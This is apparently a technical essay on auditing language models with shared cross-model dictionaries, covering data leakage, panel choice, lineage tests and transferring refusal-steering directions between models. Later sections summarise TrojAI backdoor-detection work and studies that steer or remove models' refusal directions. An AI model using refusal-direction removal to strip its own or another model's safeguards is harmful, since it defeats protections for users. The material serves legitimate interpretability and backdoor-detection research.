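Researchers can easily select on the test data without noticing. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they may alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. The paper praises an early study for stating that its researchers chose the time windows after inspecting the differences. It notes that this practice raises the rate of false positives unless a correction is applied. An auditor who tries a few coordinates, reads the model's answers and adjusts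 the list runs much the same risk.

Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, point out that researchers fit the analysis window to the recorded data so that they can adapt to differences between experiments and find effects where earlier work would not have looked. An auditor who searched only coordinates known from earlier models would similarly miss anything new. Searching widely is reasonable as long as the auditor measures the reported effect on data that was not used in the search.

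### How large the parts might be

The standard deviations in the illustration are invented, and real ones could make leakage trivial or severe. Research on circuits, the sub-networks that carry out a particular task in a model, suggests that the prompt part and the noise are not small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's causal effect varies strongly from one input to the next, and describes the effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property. Methods for finding circuits amplify this variation, and small changes to the input data or the settings can produce very different circuits.

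Their result concerns single inputs, and averaging over many prompts reduces the variation. If a coordinate's effect has a standard deviation of 5 across individual prompts, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard deviation of only 0.5. But prompts from one dataset are rarely independent. If half of them are about computer crime, whatever makes a coordinate work well on that topic will not average out.

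Ognev and colleagues provide some evidence about the common part. In each of four models, they scored 100 coordinates for faithfulness, meaning whether intervening on the coordinate changed the behaviour in its description. The scores correlated between models at 0.37 or 0.46, depending on how they produced the descriptions. The clarity of the descriptions, which does not depend on any intervention, correlated at more than 0.9. The models may therefore be very similar in what a coordinate responds to but much less similar in what it does.

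In the illustration, the effects in two models on the same prompts correlate at 0.17 without a common part and at 0.29 with one. If faithfulness scores behave like effects, real coordinates share more than the made-up ones do. But Ognev and colleagues evaluated all four models on the same text, so the correlation may reflect the text as well as the coordinates. The dictionary was also trained on all four models, which may raise their agreement.

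An auditor can separate these sources with the panel alone, by measuring the effects of many coordinates in several models on two separate sets of prompts. The following covariances, taken across coordinates, isolate the parts:

- between different models on different prompts: the variance of the common part
- between different models on the same prompts: the common and prompt parts together
- within one model on different prompts: the common and model-specific parts together

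With no common part, the illustration would give 0, 0.25 and 1. An auditor who found these values would know, before attaching any target, that the coordinates were unlikely to transfer.

### The gap in fit between panel members and held-out models

A target in the panel can influence the audit even if nobody ranks coordinates by their effect in it, because it helps determine which coordinates exist. Wu and Che's two atlases give some idea of how much a place in the panel changes the quality of fit, since Qwen belongs to the panel of Atlas A and Mistral to that of Atlas B:

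| | Qwen in panel | Qwen held out | Mistral in panel | Mistral held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Rise in prediction loss, in nats | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

For the second row, Wu and Che replaced the model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measured how much its next-token prediction loss rose. A rise of 1.04 nats means the model assigns the correct token, on a geometric average, about 35% of the probability it did before, and a rise of 0.27 nats means about 76%.

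They also report the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions shift, whether or not they get worse. For Qwen it rises roughly sevenfold, from about 0.18 inside the panel to 1.25 outside. But the divergence is not always higher for a held-out model than for a panel member. Mistral's value as a held-out target is 0.43, about the same as the 0.44 for OLMo, which belongs to the panel.

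Wu and Che read Qwen's gap as a measurement of panel coverage. They argue that the atlas can represent Qwen when Qwen is in the panel, so the poorer fit when Qwen is left out must come from structure that the other four models lack. They convincingly rule out one alternative, that Atlas B is simply a worse dictionary, by showing that the three models shared by both panels have nearly the same FVU in each atlas: 0.32 and 0.31 for Llama, 0.41 in both for Gemma, and 0.38 in both for OLMo.

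But removing Qwen from the panel changes more than coverage, because panel members also feed the encoder. The code can record what Qwen is doing at each token only while Qwen is in the panel. Suppose all five models have a coordinate for being unsure about the next word, but Qwen is unsure at different words from the others. With Qwen held out, the fit would be poor even though the panel covers the concept and Qwen has a direction for it, because the code would record when the panel is unsure, not when Qwen is.

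The decoders differ as well, because only the panel members' decoders were trained together with the encoder. The comparison also replaces Qwen with Mistral in the panel, rather than only removing Qwen. A cleaner design would keep Llama, Gemma and OLMo fixed and train the atlas with and without Qwen.

The two rows of the table also differ on which model is further from its panel. Leaving the panel raises FVU by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, so if the rise in FVU measured coverage, Mistral would be further from its panel. But leaving the panel raises Qwen's prediction loss about five times as much as Mistral's. One possible reason is that Qwen has a few entries with extremely large activations, which Wu and Che identify as the hardest to reconstruct. FVU per dimension counts each of these as one entry among 3,584, but an error in them may badly disturb the model's predictions.

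#### Separating coverage from the missing activations

Ognev and colleagues ran experiments that distinguish these explanations. They held out each of their four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the fourth with its own encoder and decoder, keeping the coordinates fixed. The three training models determined which coordinates were active at each token, and the held-out model's encoder set how active each one was. The held-out model's explained variance was between 97.9% and 99.7% of its value when the model was included in training from the start.

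They also tried Wu and Che's approach of fitting only a decoder, so the amounts also came from other models. For Gemma, explained variance fell from 95% to 80% of what a dictionary trained on Gemma alone achieved. For Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model with a different architecture, it fell from 94% to 88%. The coordinates were the same in both arrangements, so the loss must come from the missing amounts, not from missing concepts.

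If the larger models behave similarly, much of the gap in the atlas exists because the code contains no information from the target. The comparison calls for caution because Ognev and colleagues used models of one to two billion parameters and a different layer. For their decoder-only version, they also used one model's code at a time and reported the best result, while Wu and Che's encoder combines four models. Still, the losses in the atlas are much larger than 2%. Outside the panel, explained variance falls by 43% for Qwen and 37% for Mistral. Some of that drop may be a real lack of coverage, especially for Qwen, but FVU cannot measure how much.

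Wu and Che offer decoder support as further evidence. They attached all five models to each atlas with freshly fitted decoders to remove the difference in fitting. They then compared the lengths of each model's directions with those of the panel's trained decoders. The cosine similarity averaged 0.83 to 0.84 for panel members, but was 0.71 for Mistral on Atlas A and 0.34 for Qwen on Atlas B.

However, these values depend on scale. Wu and Che took the logarithm of each length but did not divide by the model's median, although they do so elsewhere. Suppose the log-lengths of three directions are −1, −2 and −3 in one model, and 1, 0 and −1 in another. The second model has the same profile with every direction about seven times as long, but the cosine similarity is only 0.38. Unless all activations and codes are on a common scale, a low similarity may have nothing to do with how the target uses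 the coordinates, so Qwen's 0.34 is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Choosing coordinates jointly and alone

A panel member can also influence which coordinates count as active when an auditor measures agreement between models. This influence is explicit in *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), which trains a shared dictionary on two image encoders and a text encoder. For each of these three models, a separate encoder into the dictionary scores every coordinate. SPARC adds up the scores across the models and requires every model to use the coordinates with the highest totals.

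With this rule, 84.4% of the coordinates were active in all three models and none were active in only one or two. When each model chose its own coordinates, 48.8% were active in just two. The rule produces the aligned coordinates that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues wanted, but the absence of partly shared coordinates is a consequence of the rule, so it cannot count as independent evidence that the models represent the same concepts.

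Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on their four language models and then let each model choose coordinates from its own scores alone. They did the same with SharedSAE, their own method. The table gives the share of variance that each dictionary explains:

| | SPARC, joint choice | SPARC, own choice | SharedSAE, joint choice | SharedSAE, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.798 | 0.804 |
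| Llama | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.785 | 0.794 |
| OLMo | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Gemma | 0.631 | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0.821 |

Three of the models lose little under SPARC, but Gemma's figure falls sharply, probably because its coordinates were never selected from its own activations alone during training. SharedSAE selects coordinates from a single random model on half of the training steps. In a smaller experiment by Ognev and colleagues, Gemma's explained variance with its own selection was 0.155 without this feature and 0.713 with it active on a quarter of the steps. So Gemma's activations contained enough information to select suitable coordinates, but its encoder had learned to rely on the other models.

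Agreement between models changes even more. Ognev and colleagues correlated each coordinate's values between pairs of models and took the median. Under joint choice, the median was 0.937 for SPARC and 0.901 for SharedSAE. With a separate choice for each model, it fell to zero for SPARC and 0.785 for SharedSAE.

The zero overstates the disagreement. When the four models chose separately, they still shared 49 of 128 coordinates at a typical token under SPARC, compared with 59 under SharedSAE. The joint choice had used only about 7,600 of SPARC's coordinates, and the pairs that include Gemma still correlated at 0.74 to 0.77 on roughly those coordinates. The other pairs used far more of the dictionary when choosing alone, including many coordinates that rarely fire. The joint choice had kept these coordinates out of the measurement, and the pairs did not agree at all on most of them.

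In the atlas, too, each panel member's FVU is measured using a code that includes information from the other three, and Wu and Che do not report how well the code works when it comes from one member alone. An auditor who compares a held-out target with these figures is comparing a model that contributed nothing to the code with models whose results reflect both their own contributions and those of the other members.

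### What a direct measurement would require

These comparisons measure fit or agreement, not how much leakage inflates a causal effect. It would be a mistake to infer one from the other. Qwen, for example, had a poor fit but responded strongly to refusal steering.

Wu and Che report steering only held-out targets, so their results lack the in-panel half of the comparison. The two atlases they trained would be enough to supply it. Mistral is the better candidate, because its refusal rate has more room to rise. An auditor could rank coordinates for refusal in Atlas B, where Mistral's own activations contribute to the ranking, and again in Atlas A, where they do not. In both cases, the auditor would fit Mistral's decoder on the same neutral text, to keep decoder quality equal, and steer with additions of the same size.

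Testing each set of coordinates on both the requests used for the ranking and new ones would fill all four cells of the illustration's table. On new requests, any advantage for Atlas B would estimate what Mistral's place in the panel adds, aside from any effect of having Qwen in one panel and Mistral in the other. For Atlas A, the difference between results on old and new requests would estimate what reusing the prompts adds, if the new requests are as hard to refuse as the old ones.

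## Choosing a panel and a target that is independent of it

In the illustration above, a coordinate chosen on the panel had an expected effect of zero in a held-out target on new prompts. This assumed that the target's model-specific part is unrelated to those of the panel models. The assumption fails if the panel includes a close relative of the target. Suppose the target's model-specific part correlates at 0.8 with that of one of the four panel models. The expected effect in the target is then 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.86, nearly as large as in that panel model, even though the auditor never used the target to choose the coordinate.

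A weak link to every member can do as much as a strong link to one. If the model-specific parts of all five models correlate with one another at 0.3, the variance of the panel averages rises from 0.5625 to 0.7875, and the expected effect in the target is:

3.24 × 0.3 / √0.7875 = 1.10

This effect is real, and the auditor would find it again in other models with the same background. But the auditor would be wrong to expect it in a model with a different background.

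### How a target can be related to the panel

Two models are most directly linked when one is built from the other's weights. CodeLlama's developers started with Llama 2's trained weights and trained them further (fine-tuning). Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by deleting parts of Llama 3.1 8B (pruning) and then training the smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation).

Distillation can also link models that share no weights, because the student model can start from random weights. Models of different sizes in the same family often have separate weights but the same developer, data and training recipe. Models from unrelated developers may also share training text. For example, three organisations trained models on the Pile, a public text collection.

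Related models tend to behave alike. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted which benchmark questions a language model would answer correctly, using data on up to 2,934 models. Adding information about which models descend from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Their result concerns benchmark answers rather than internal directions, but it suggests that a held-out fine-tune is not fully independent of a panel that includes its parent.

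### Leaving out a model, a family or a lineage

An auditor can exclude more or less of the target's background, and the claim that a successful test supports changes accordingly:

| Left out of the panel | What may remain in it | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|---|
| The target alone | Its base model, fine-tunes and siblings | The coordinate survives the differences between the target and its relatives |
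| Every model in the target's family | Other developers' models built from its weights or outputs | The coordinate carries over to another family, which may still share ancestry |
| Every model with known common ancestry | Models with undocumented links or overlapping data | The coordinate carries over to separately developed models |

Leaving only the target out of the panel is enough for some purposes. A company that fine-tunes the same base model every month may only want to know whether its dictionary still works on the latest version. But an auditor preparing for a new developer's first release needs to leave out a whole lineage.

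A model's name is not a reliable way to tell which model it was trained from. Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 is unrelated to Llama 2. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has DeepSeek's name but started from Meta's weights, so a panel without any of Meta's own models could still include a descendant of Llama.

Wu and Che describe their five models as having distinct training lineages. Each comes from a different developer, so holding out one model also holds out its family. The models may still share training data, and developers often disclose too little about their data to check this directly.

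### Sequestered models in backdoor detection

Researchers studying backdoors have used model-level splits on a much larger scale. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern in an image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams in the programme built detectors that examine a trained model for trojans.

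The organisers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and divided them by round. In the June 2020 image round, they gave the teams 1,000 models for training and kept 100 for testing and 100 as a further holdout. In an October 2024 language-model round, they released 11 models and tested on 136.

The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which the US standards institute NIST ran on machines without network access, so the teams never handled the test models. According to Reese and colleagues, giving the teams the models would have let them intervene manually and would have leaked information about the trojans. NIST also ran submitted detectors on the training models to measure how much the detectors overfitted.

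Within each round, the organisers held out individual models built for the same task, so a good score supports a claim about further models of that kind. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) lists four architectures for the 960 models in a round on recognising names in text. The training set had 192 models, or about 48 per architecture on average. Unless the organisers put different architectures in the training and test sets, a test model would have had many close counterparts in training.

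The programme's experience suggests that such counterparts matter. In the early image rounds, the organisers trained every model from its own random starting weights. Later they inserted trojans into pre-trained models, whose weights then changed little. Reese and colleagues say that this change in method made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that analyse weights. A detector could look for small changes from known starting weights, which would be less useful on a model with a different origin.

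Techniques also transferred poorly between kinds of model. A technique that worked for image recognition often failed for language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. Detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights worked best on small models when a reference set was available. For larger models, the most successful approach was to search each model for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

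A sequestered set is also useful only for a limited time. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), the training, test and hold-out models from each round can now be downloaded, so researchers can tune new detectors on models that earlier teams never saw. A popular held-out target in interpretability would likewise stop being a useful test once auditors had adjusted their methods to it.

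### Testing for shared weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The tests rely on the arbitrary order of the thousands of hidden units in each layer. If two models started separately, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles unit 4,000. Fine-tuning changes the units but keeps their order, so unit 17 in a fine-tuned model should still resemble unit 17 in the original more than it resembles the other units.

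For two models of the same architecture, one version of the test works as follows:

1. Take the weights that feed into each hidden unit in corresponding layers.
2. Compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely this matching follows the original order of the units.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the models had started independently, and combine the p-values across layers.

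Zhu and colleagues applied this to 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values, including pairs with Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. For example, the next-token predictions of some independently trained models are closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

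A developer could defeat this test by reordering the hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second test, which matches the two models' units twice, using activations from two parts of the same layer. Reordering changes both matchings in the same way, so they should still agree if the models are related. The second test also works across architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used for Llama 3.2 3B. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as valid p-values would be.

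Neither test is designed to detect a link through data or through a teacher's outputs. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different data order. After up to 18 billion tokens of training, the test on weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so it found no sign of a link. That result is correct by their definition of independence, but the two models had the same architecture, data and training method. An auditor who held out one and kept the other in the panel could not claim that the panel excluded the held-out model's lineage.

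The tests also do not distinguish a parent model from a sibling, but this hardly matters when leaving out a lineage, because the auditor would exclude both.

### Comparing the tokens that models predict

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, propose a similarity score that also responds to shared data. They give each model the same 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each prompt, they take the last token's activation from a layer near the end of the model, convert it into scores over the vocabulary, and keep the 20 highest-ranked tokens. The overlap between two models is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of 20 share 10 tokens, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

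Some overlap arises from common words and shared tokenizers, whatever the prompt. To correct for this, they subtract the average overlap between the two models' lists for different prompts. The averages for 32 models were:

| How the two models are related | Overlap | Corrected overlap | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on the same data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A fine-tune and its known base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
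| Two sizes within one lineage group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known link | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The three pairs that share training data all come from Pythia, a series of models trained on the Pile, so their similarity might reflect a common developer and recipe. But Wu and colleagues also compared Pythia with other models trained on the Pile. At the final output, the corrected overlap was 0.43 for RWKV-4, which has a different architecture, and 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and uses a different tokenizer. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15 in the same comparison.

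The three fine-tuned pairs in the table all involve DeepSeek R1 distillations, which had substantial further training, so the table does not establish that shared data creates a closer link than shared weights. Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version had an uncorrected overlap of 0.81, far above anything in the table.

The score is more useful for finding a model's possible relatives than for deciding whether two particular models are related. A random pair from the same lineage group scores higher than a random pair from different groups about 86% of the time. When Wu and colleagues searched for the base models of five R1 distillations, the correct base was always among the top two of 33 candidates, but it came first only once. They advise against using the averages as a threshold for individual pairs. The score may also understate links between models with different tokenizers,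 which can split the same continuation into different tokens.

In a comparison relevant to the atlas panels, Wu and colleagues found an overlap of 0.20 between Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, close to the average for models with no documented relationship. They used the base version of Qwen, but instruction tuning changed its score pattern relatively little. The overlap therefore gives no reason to suspect a special link between the two families.

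An auditor can run both kinds of check on the target and each panel member. A tiny p-value from the weight test rules out a claim that the two models have separate lineages, while an unusually high token overlap needs an explanation. Neither check measures how strongly the model-specific effects of steering are correlated, which is what matters in the illustration.

### Does common ancestry explain common structure?

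Keeping the target's relatives out of the panel matters less if unrelated models have the same structure. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) investigated whether they do for one property, truth, in fourteen models of up to about three billion parameters. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or the continent a place is on, Vicidomini found a direction that separates true sentences from false ones. The angles between these directions can be compared across models even when their activations have different numbers of dimensions.

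The arrangements agreed in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for measurement noise. Vicidomini had predicted that this agreement would come from shared distillation lineage. Meta had distilled the two Llama 3.2 models in the set and Google had distilled the small Gemma 2 model, but the developers of OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama had trained from scratch without a teacher. If distillation explained the agreement, OLMo and TinyLlama should have agreed less with the other models, but TinyLlama ranked fifth of fourteen for average agreement and OLMo seventh, both ahead of the Llama 3.2 and Gemma models.

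This is good evidence that distillation did not produce the common arrangement. Still, models in the same study agreed more within families (0.86 on average) than between them (0.79), a difference of 3.8 standard errors.

That comparison is not a clean test of ancestry either. Five of the fourteen models are versions of Qwen2.5, so they supply ten of the fifteen within-family pairs. The total is fifteen only if TinyLlama counts as part of the Llama family, although its developers trained it from scratch. The pairs also share models, so a standard error that treats the pairs as independent would be too small.

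The negative result is narrow because every measurement uses one dataset of simple facts. Agreement between angles also does not establish that steering along the directions has the same effect. Models trained from scratch may still be linked through their training data. OLMo and TinyLlama were trained on different datasets, but both datasets are largely web text and probably contain many of the same facts.

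Refusal and political framing depend more on each developer's post-training, so models that share it could have something in common that others lack. Vicidomini found a hint that post-training can matter even for facts. The instruction-tuned Gemma had the lowest average agreement of all fourteen models, at 0.67, although instruction tuning hardly changed the arrangement in Qwen. The finding makes close relatives less of a concern when an audit tests coordinates for common facts, but it is little reason to include them when the audit tests refusal.

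### Choosing the panel's members

Relationships within the panel matter too, because related models provide less independent evidence. If the model-specific parts of n panel members all correlate at ρ, averaging over them reduces the variance of those parts only as much as averaging over this many unrelated models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 uncorrelated ones. A panel of four Qwen models would therefore cancel out very little of what is specific to Qwen, and a coordinate that worked in all four might work only in Qwen models.

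A varied panel avoids this problem and covers more of what an unfamiliar target might contain. But Wu and Che point out that any trait that all the panel's members share becomes normal for that panel. If all four members flatter their users, a target that does the same will not stand out. The atlas may well have a coordinate for flattery, which the auditor could inspect and steer, but the residual channel would not flag the target's flattery. Choosing models from different developers does not help if those developers have all trained the same habit into their models.

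A narrow panel has the opposite fault. If all its models were trained mainly on English text, ordinary Chinese grammar in the target may end up in the residual and look peculiar to that model. The political framing in Qwen carries a similar risk. Wu and Che recommend that auditors name the panel in their reports, and that they explain its role when they publish sensitive findings about national or political groups.

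The right panel depends on the question. To test whether a coordinate carries over to new models, the auditor needs a varied panel and a target unrelated to any of its members. To find out what a fine-tune added, the panel should include the base model, so that the atlas accounts for what the fine-tune inherited. The residual should then contain less inherited material that could be mistaken for an addition.

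Larger panels also take more compute to run, and a dictionary of fixed size has to represent more models. Repeating an audit with one panel member replaced may be a more efficient use of the same effort. For the Qwen finding, the auditor could replace one of the four Western models with a model from another Chinese developer. If the political cluster then disappeared from the residual, the framing would probably be common to both developers' models rather than peculiar to Qwen.

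## Attaching the target without giving away the answer

Even a target unrelated to every model in the panel can influence the audit when the auditor attaches it, because attaching it requires the target's activations.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine small Pythia models trained separately from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations less accurately than predicting their mean would have. McCann then used a single batch of paired activations to fit a rotation between the two activation spaces, after which the same autoencoder explained almost as much variance as it did in its own model. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so even for near-identical models, an auditor cannot guess where the second one represents a concept.

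After attachment, "held out" can still mean that the target had no part in defining the coordinates, and that nothing connected with the audited behaviour entered the fit. How much of this holds depends on the text the auditor uses:

| Attachment data | What the fit contains about the target | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Its activations on ordinary content | The direction carries over to a behaviour that stayed out of the fit |
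| Unlabelled prompts of the audited kind | Also its activations on those prompts | The direction works in the target, but the fit may have supplied much of it |
| The same prompts with labels | Also which activations belong to which category | The target has a direction that controls the behaviour |

Wu and Che's target decoder belongs in the first row. The auditor also has to decide how much freedom the map should have.

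### Free linear maps and rotations

Suppose an auditor fits a ridge regression map W from a source model's activations to the target's, using n prompts. If we put any source direction u into this map, the result is a weighted sum of the target's own activations on those prompts:

uW = w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂ + … + wₙ·yₙ

Here yᵢ is the target's activation on prompt i, minus the average. The source direction affects only the weights. If half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and the target's activations differ mainly by category, most choices of weights give a sum that points largely along the target's own refusal direction, forwards or backwards.

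A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Say each model has one axis for refusal and one for topic, and the target's activations vary five times as much along its refusal axis as the source's do. An accurate map has to multiply the refusal component by five. An arbitrary source direction with components 0.2 for refusal and 0.98 for topic then becomes 1.0 and 0.98, and its cosine with the refusal axis rises from 0.2 to 0.71. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

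Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran into this problem in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* when they mapped refusal directions between models with different architectures. They fitted ridge maps on harmful and harmless prompts, and some random source directions, once mapped, had a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A mapped random direction can therefore contain part of the target's refusal direction, so they removed that component before using it as a control.

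The cleaned control shows whether the rest of the map's output affects refusals. The auditor also needs the uncleaned version to find out how much of the carried direction's effect an arbitrary source direction would have had, because cleaning removes the component in question.

An auditor can instead restrict the map to a rotation, usually with orthogonal Procrustes. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the arbitrary direction in the example would keep its cosine of 0.2. But a rotation can take any single direction to any other, so one fitted on harmful and harmless prompts will align the main contrast in one model with the main contrast in the other, even if little else corresponds. Many directions lining up at once is stronger evidence.

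Bosco and Srinivasan tested this by leaving out one of eight categories of harmful prompt at a time. They fitted the rotation on the other seven and used it to carry over to the target a probe, a linear score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Across categories, the carried probe's performance had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the target's own probe, and both were weakest on the same category. They first rescaled every dimension of both models, which made their procedure slightly less rigid than a plain rotation. Without this step, the carried refusal direction matched the target's own poorly.

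A rotation can be at least as accurate as a free map. *Atlas-Alignment* compares five ways of fitting a map, using 500,000 passages from the Pile for fitting and another 500,000 for evaluation. The rotation did better than linear regression and the other methods at both finding features and steering. However, McCann reports that steering vectors carried between the Pythia models came out inverted, so a map that reconstructs activations well still needs a behavioural test.

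### A study of 110 pairs of models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of fitting prompts affects what carries over from one model to another. The study used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered source-target pairs. Each source was a single model rather than a panel, and the study did not test sparse autoencoder features, so its results apply to atlas coordinates only by analogy.

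For each source, the researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. They carried this direction through a ridge map, added it to the target's activations, and counted how many of 64 new harmless instructions the target refused. They then compared the result with the effect of the target's own refusal direction:

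recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

E_carried and E_own are the refusal rates under the two directions, and E₀ is the rate without steering. If a target refuses 2% of harmless instructions without steering, 62% with its own direction and 32% with the carried one, recovery is 30/60, or 50%. The formula only makes sense when the target's own direction works. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts without steering, so the researchers excluded it as a target for refusal, leaving 100 pairs.

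They also carried over two tools that read activations without changing them. One picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested it on ARC, which contains science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For these two datasets, E in the formula is accuracy. The other is a probe for whether a review is positive.

The basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including mathematics and programming. For a second map, the researchers added task prompts, unlabelled examples of the kind of text on which the tool works. For refusal these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, none of which they used to define the direction or to test it. They also tried similar prompts from other datasets, and a map fitted only on grade-school mathematics problems:

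| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy relative to the target's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 points |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 points |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 points |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 points |

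A negative recovery means that the carried tool chose answers less accurately than the target did without it.

Control directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the 54% does not come from a general disturbance of the model. The 54% is an average over targets, which ranged from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. The 102% compares carried and native directions at a single steering strength for each target, so it does not mean that carried directions work better. Over the full range of strengths, measured in one run, carried directions recovered 95%.

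Whether the models came from the same family made little difference to refusal. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, recovery averaged 58% within families and 53% between them, and when it was fitted on task prompts, recovery averaged 102% for both. Size mattered little too, since with task prompts a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Family mattered more for ARC, where the map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 45% within families and 11% between them.

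The researchers also removed the refusal direction from the target on harmful prompts. Task prompts helped less here, raising recovery from 71% to 82%, because a direction estimated at one layer did not always fit the others. With a separate carried direction for each layer, recovery reached 101% of what the target's own layer-by-layer directions achieved.

Including 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, about 0.6% of the fitting data, raised average recovery for refusal from 54% to 102%, although the weakest of 500 runs recovered only 44%. If an auditor's supposedly neutral corpus happens to contain a few dozen harmful requests, it may therefore give much the same results as one that includes the audited behaviour on purpose.

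### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain the jump with a short derivation. Let X hold the source's activations on the fitting prompts, one row per prompt, and let Y hold the target's, both with their averages subtracted. The ridge map is:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Now suppose that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus random noise, so that Y = XA + noise. Averaged over the noise, the map turns a source direction δ into:

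δW = δSA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

Under the same assumption, the target's own direction is δA, so the error comes entirely from S. The effect of S is easiest to follow along the principal axes of the source's activations. It multiplies the component of δ along each axis by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared activations along that axis. The same factor shortens the directions of rare coordinates in the atlas. The coverage score is the share of δ's length that remains:

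c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

Suppose δ has a component of 0.6 along an axis for how instructions are phrased and 0.8 along an axis for harm, and λ is 1. Ordinary questions vary a lot in phrasing (s = 99) but hardly at all in harm (s = 0.25). The map then keeps 99% of the first component and 20% of the second:

c = √((0.6 × 0.99)² + (0.8 × 0.20)²) = 0.62

The remaining part of δ points mostly along phrasing, about 38 degrees away from the original δ. The auditor then adds 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, with values of +0.5 and −0.5 on the harm axis. Each prompt adds 0.25 to s, which rises from 0.25 to 8.25, so the map keeps 89% of the harm component. The coverage score rises to 0.93 and the angle shrinks to about 3 degrees. These 32 prompts are enough because they vary along the harm axis, where the other 5,400 prompts barely vary.

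The score also limits how far the carried direction can point away from the target's own. A component that keeps a share f of its length loses 1 − f, and f² + (1 − f)² is never more than 1. The lost part of δ is therefore at most √(1 − c²) times its original length. If θ is the angle between the two directions in the target, it follows that:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The factor κ is 1 when A is a rotation, and larger when A stretches other directions more than δ. The limit is loose because c measures how much of δ is lost in total, not how evenly that loss is spread across its components. If every component shrinks by half, c is only 0.5, but the direction stays the same.

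Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage and recovery rose together, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.71 depending on the tool. For refusal, average coverage was 0.46 with mathematics problems, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with task prompts. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. However, tools with similar coverage can differ widely in recovery. With ordinary questions, ARC had coverage of 0.58 and recovery of 16%, while TruthfulQA had coverage of 0.64 and recovery of 77%.

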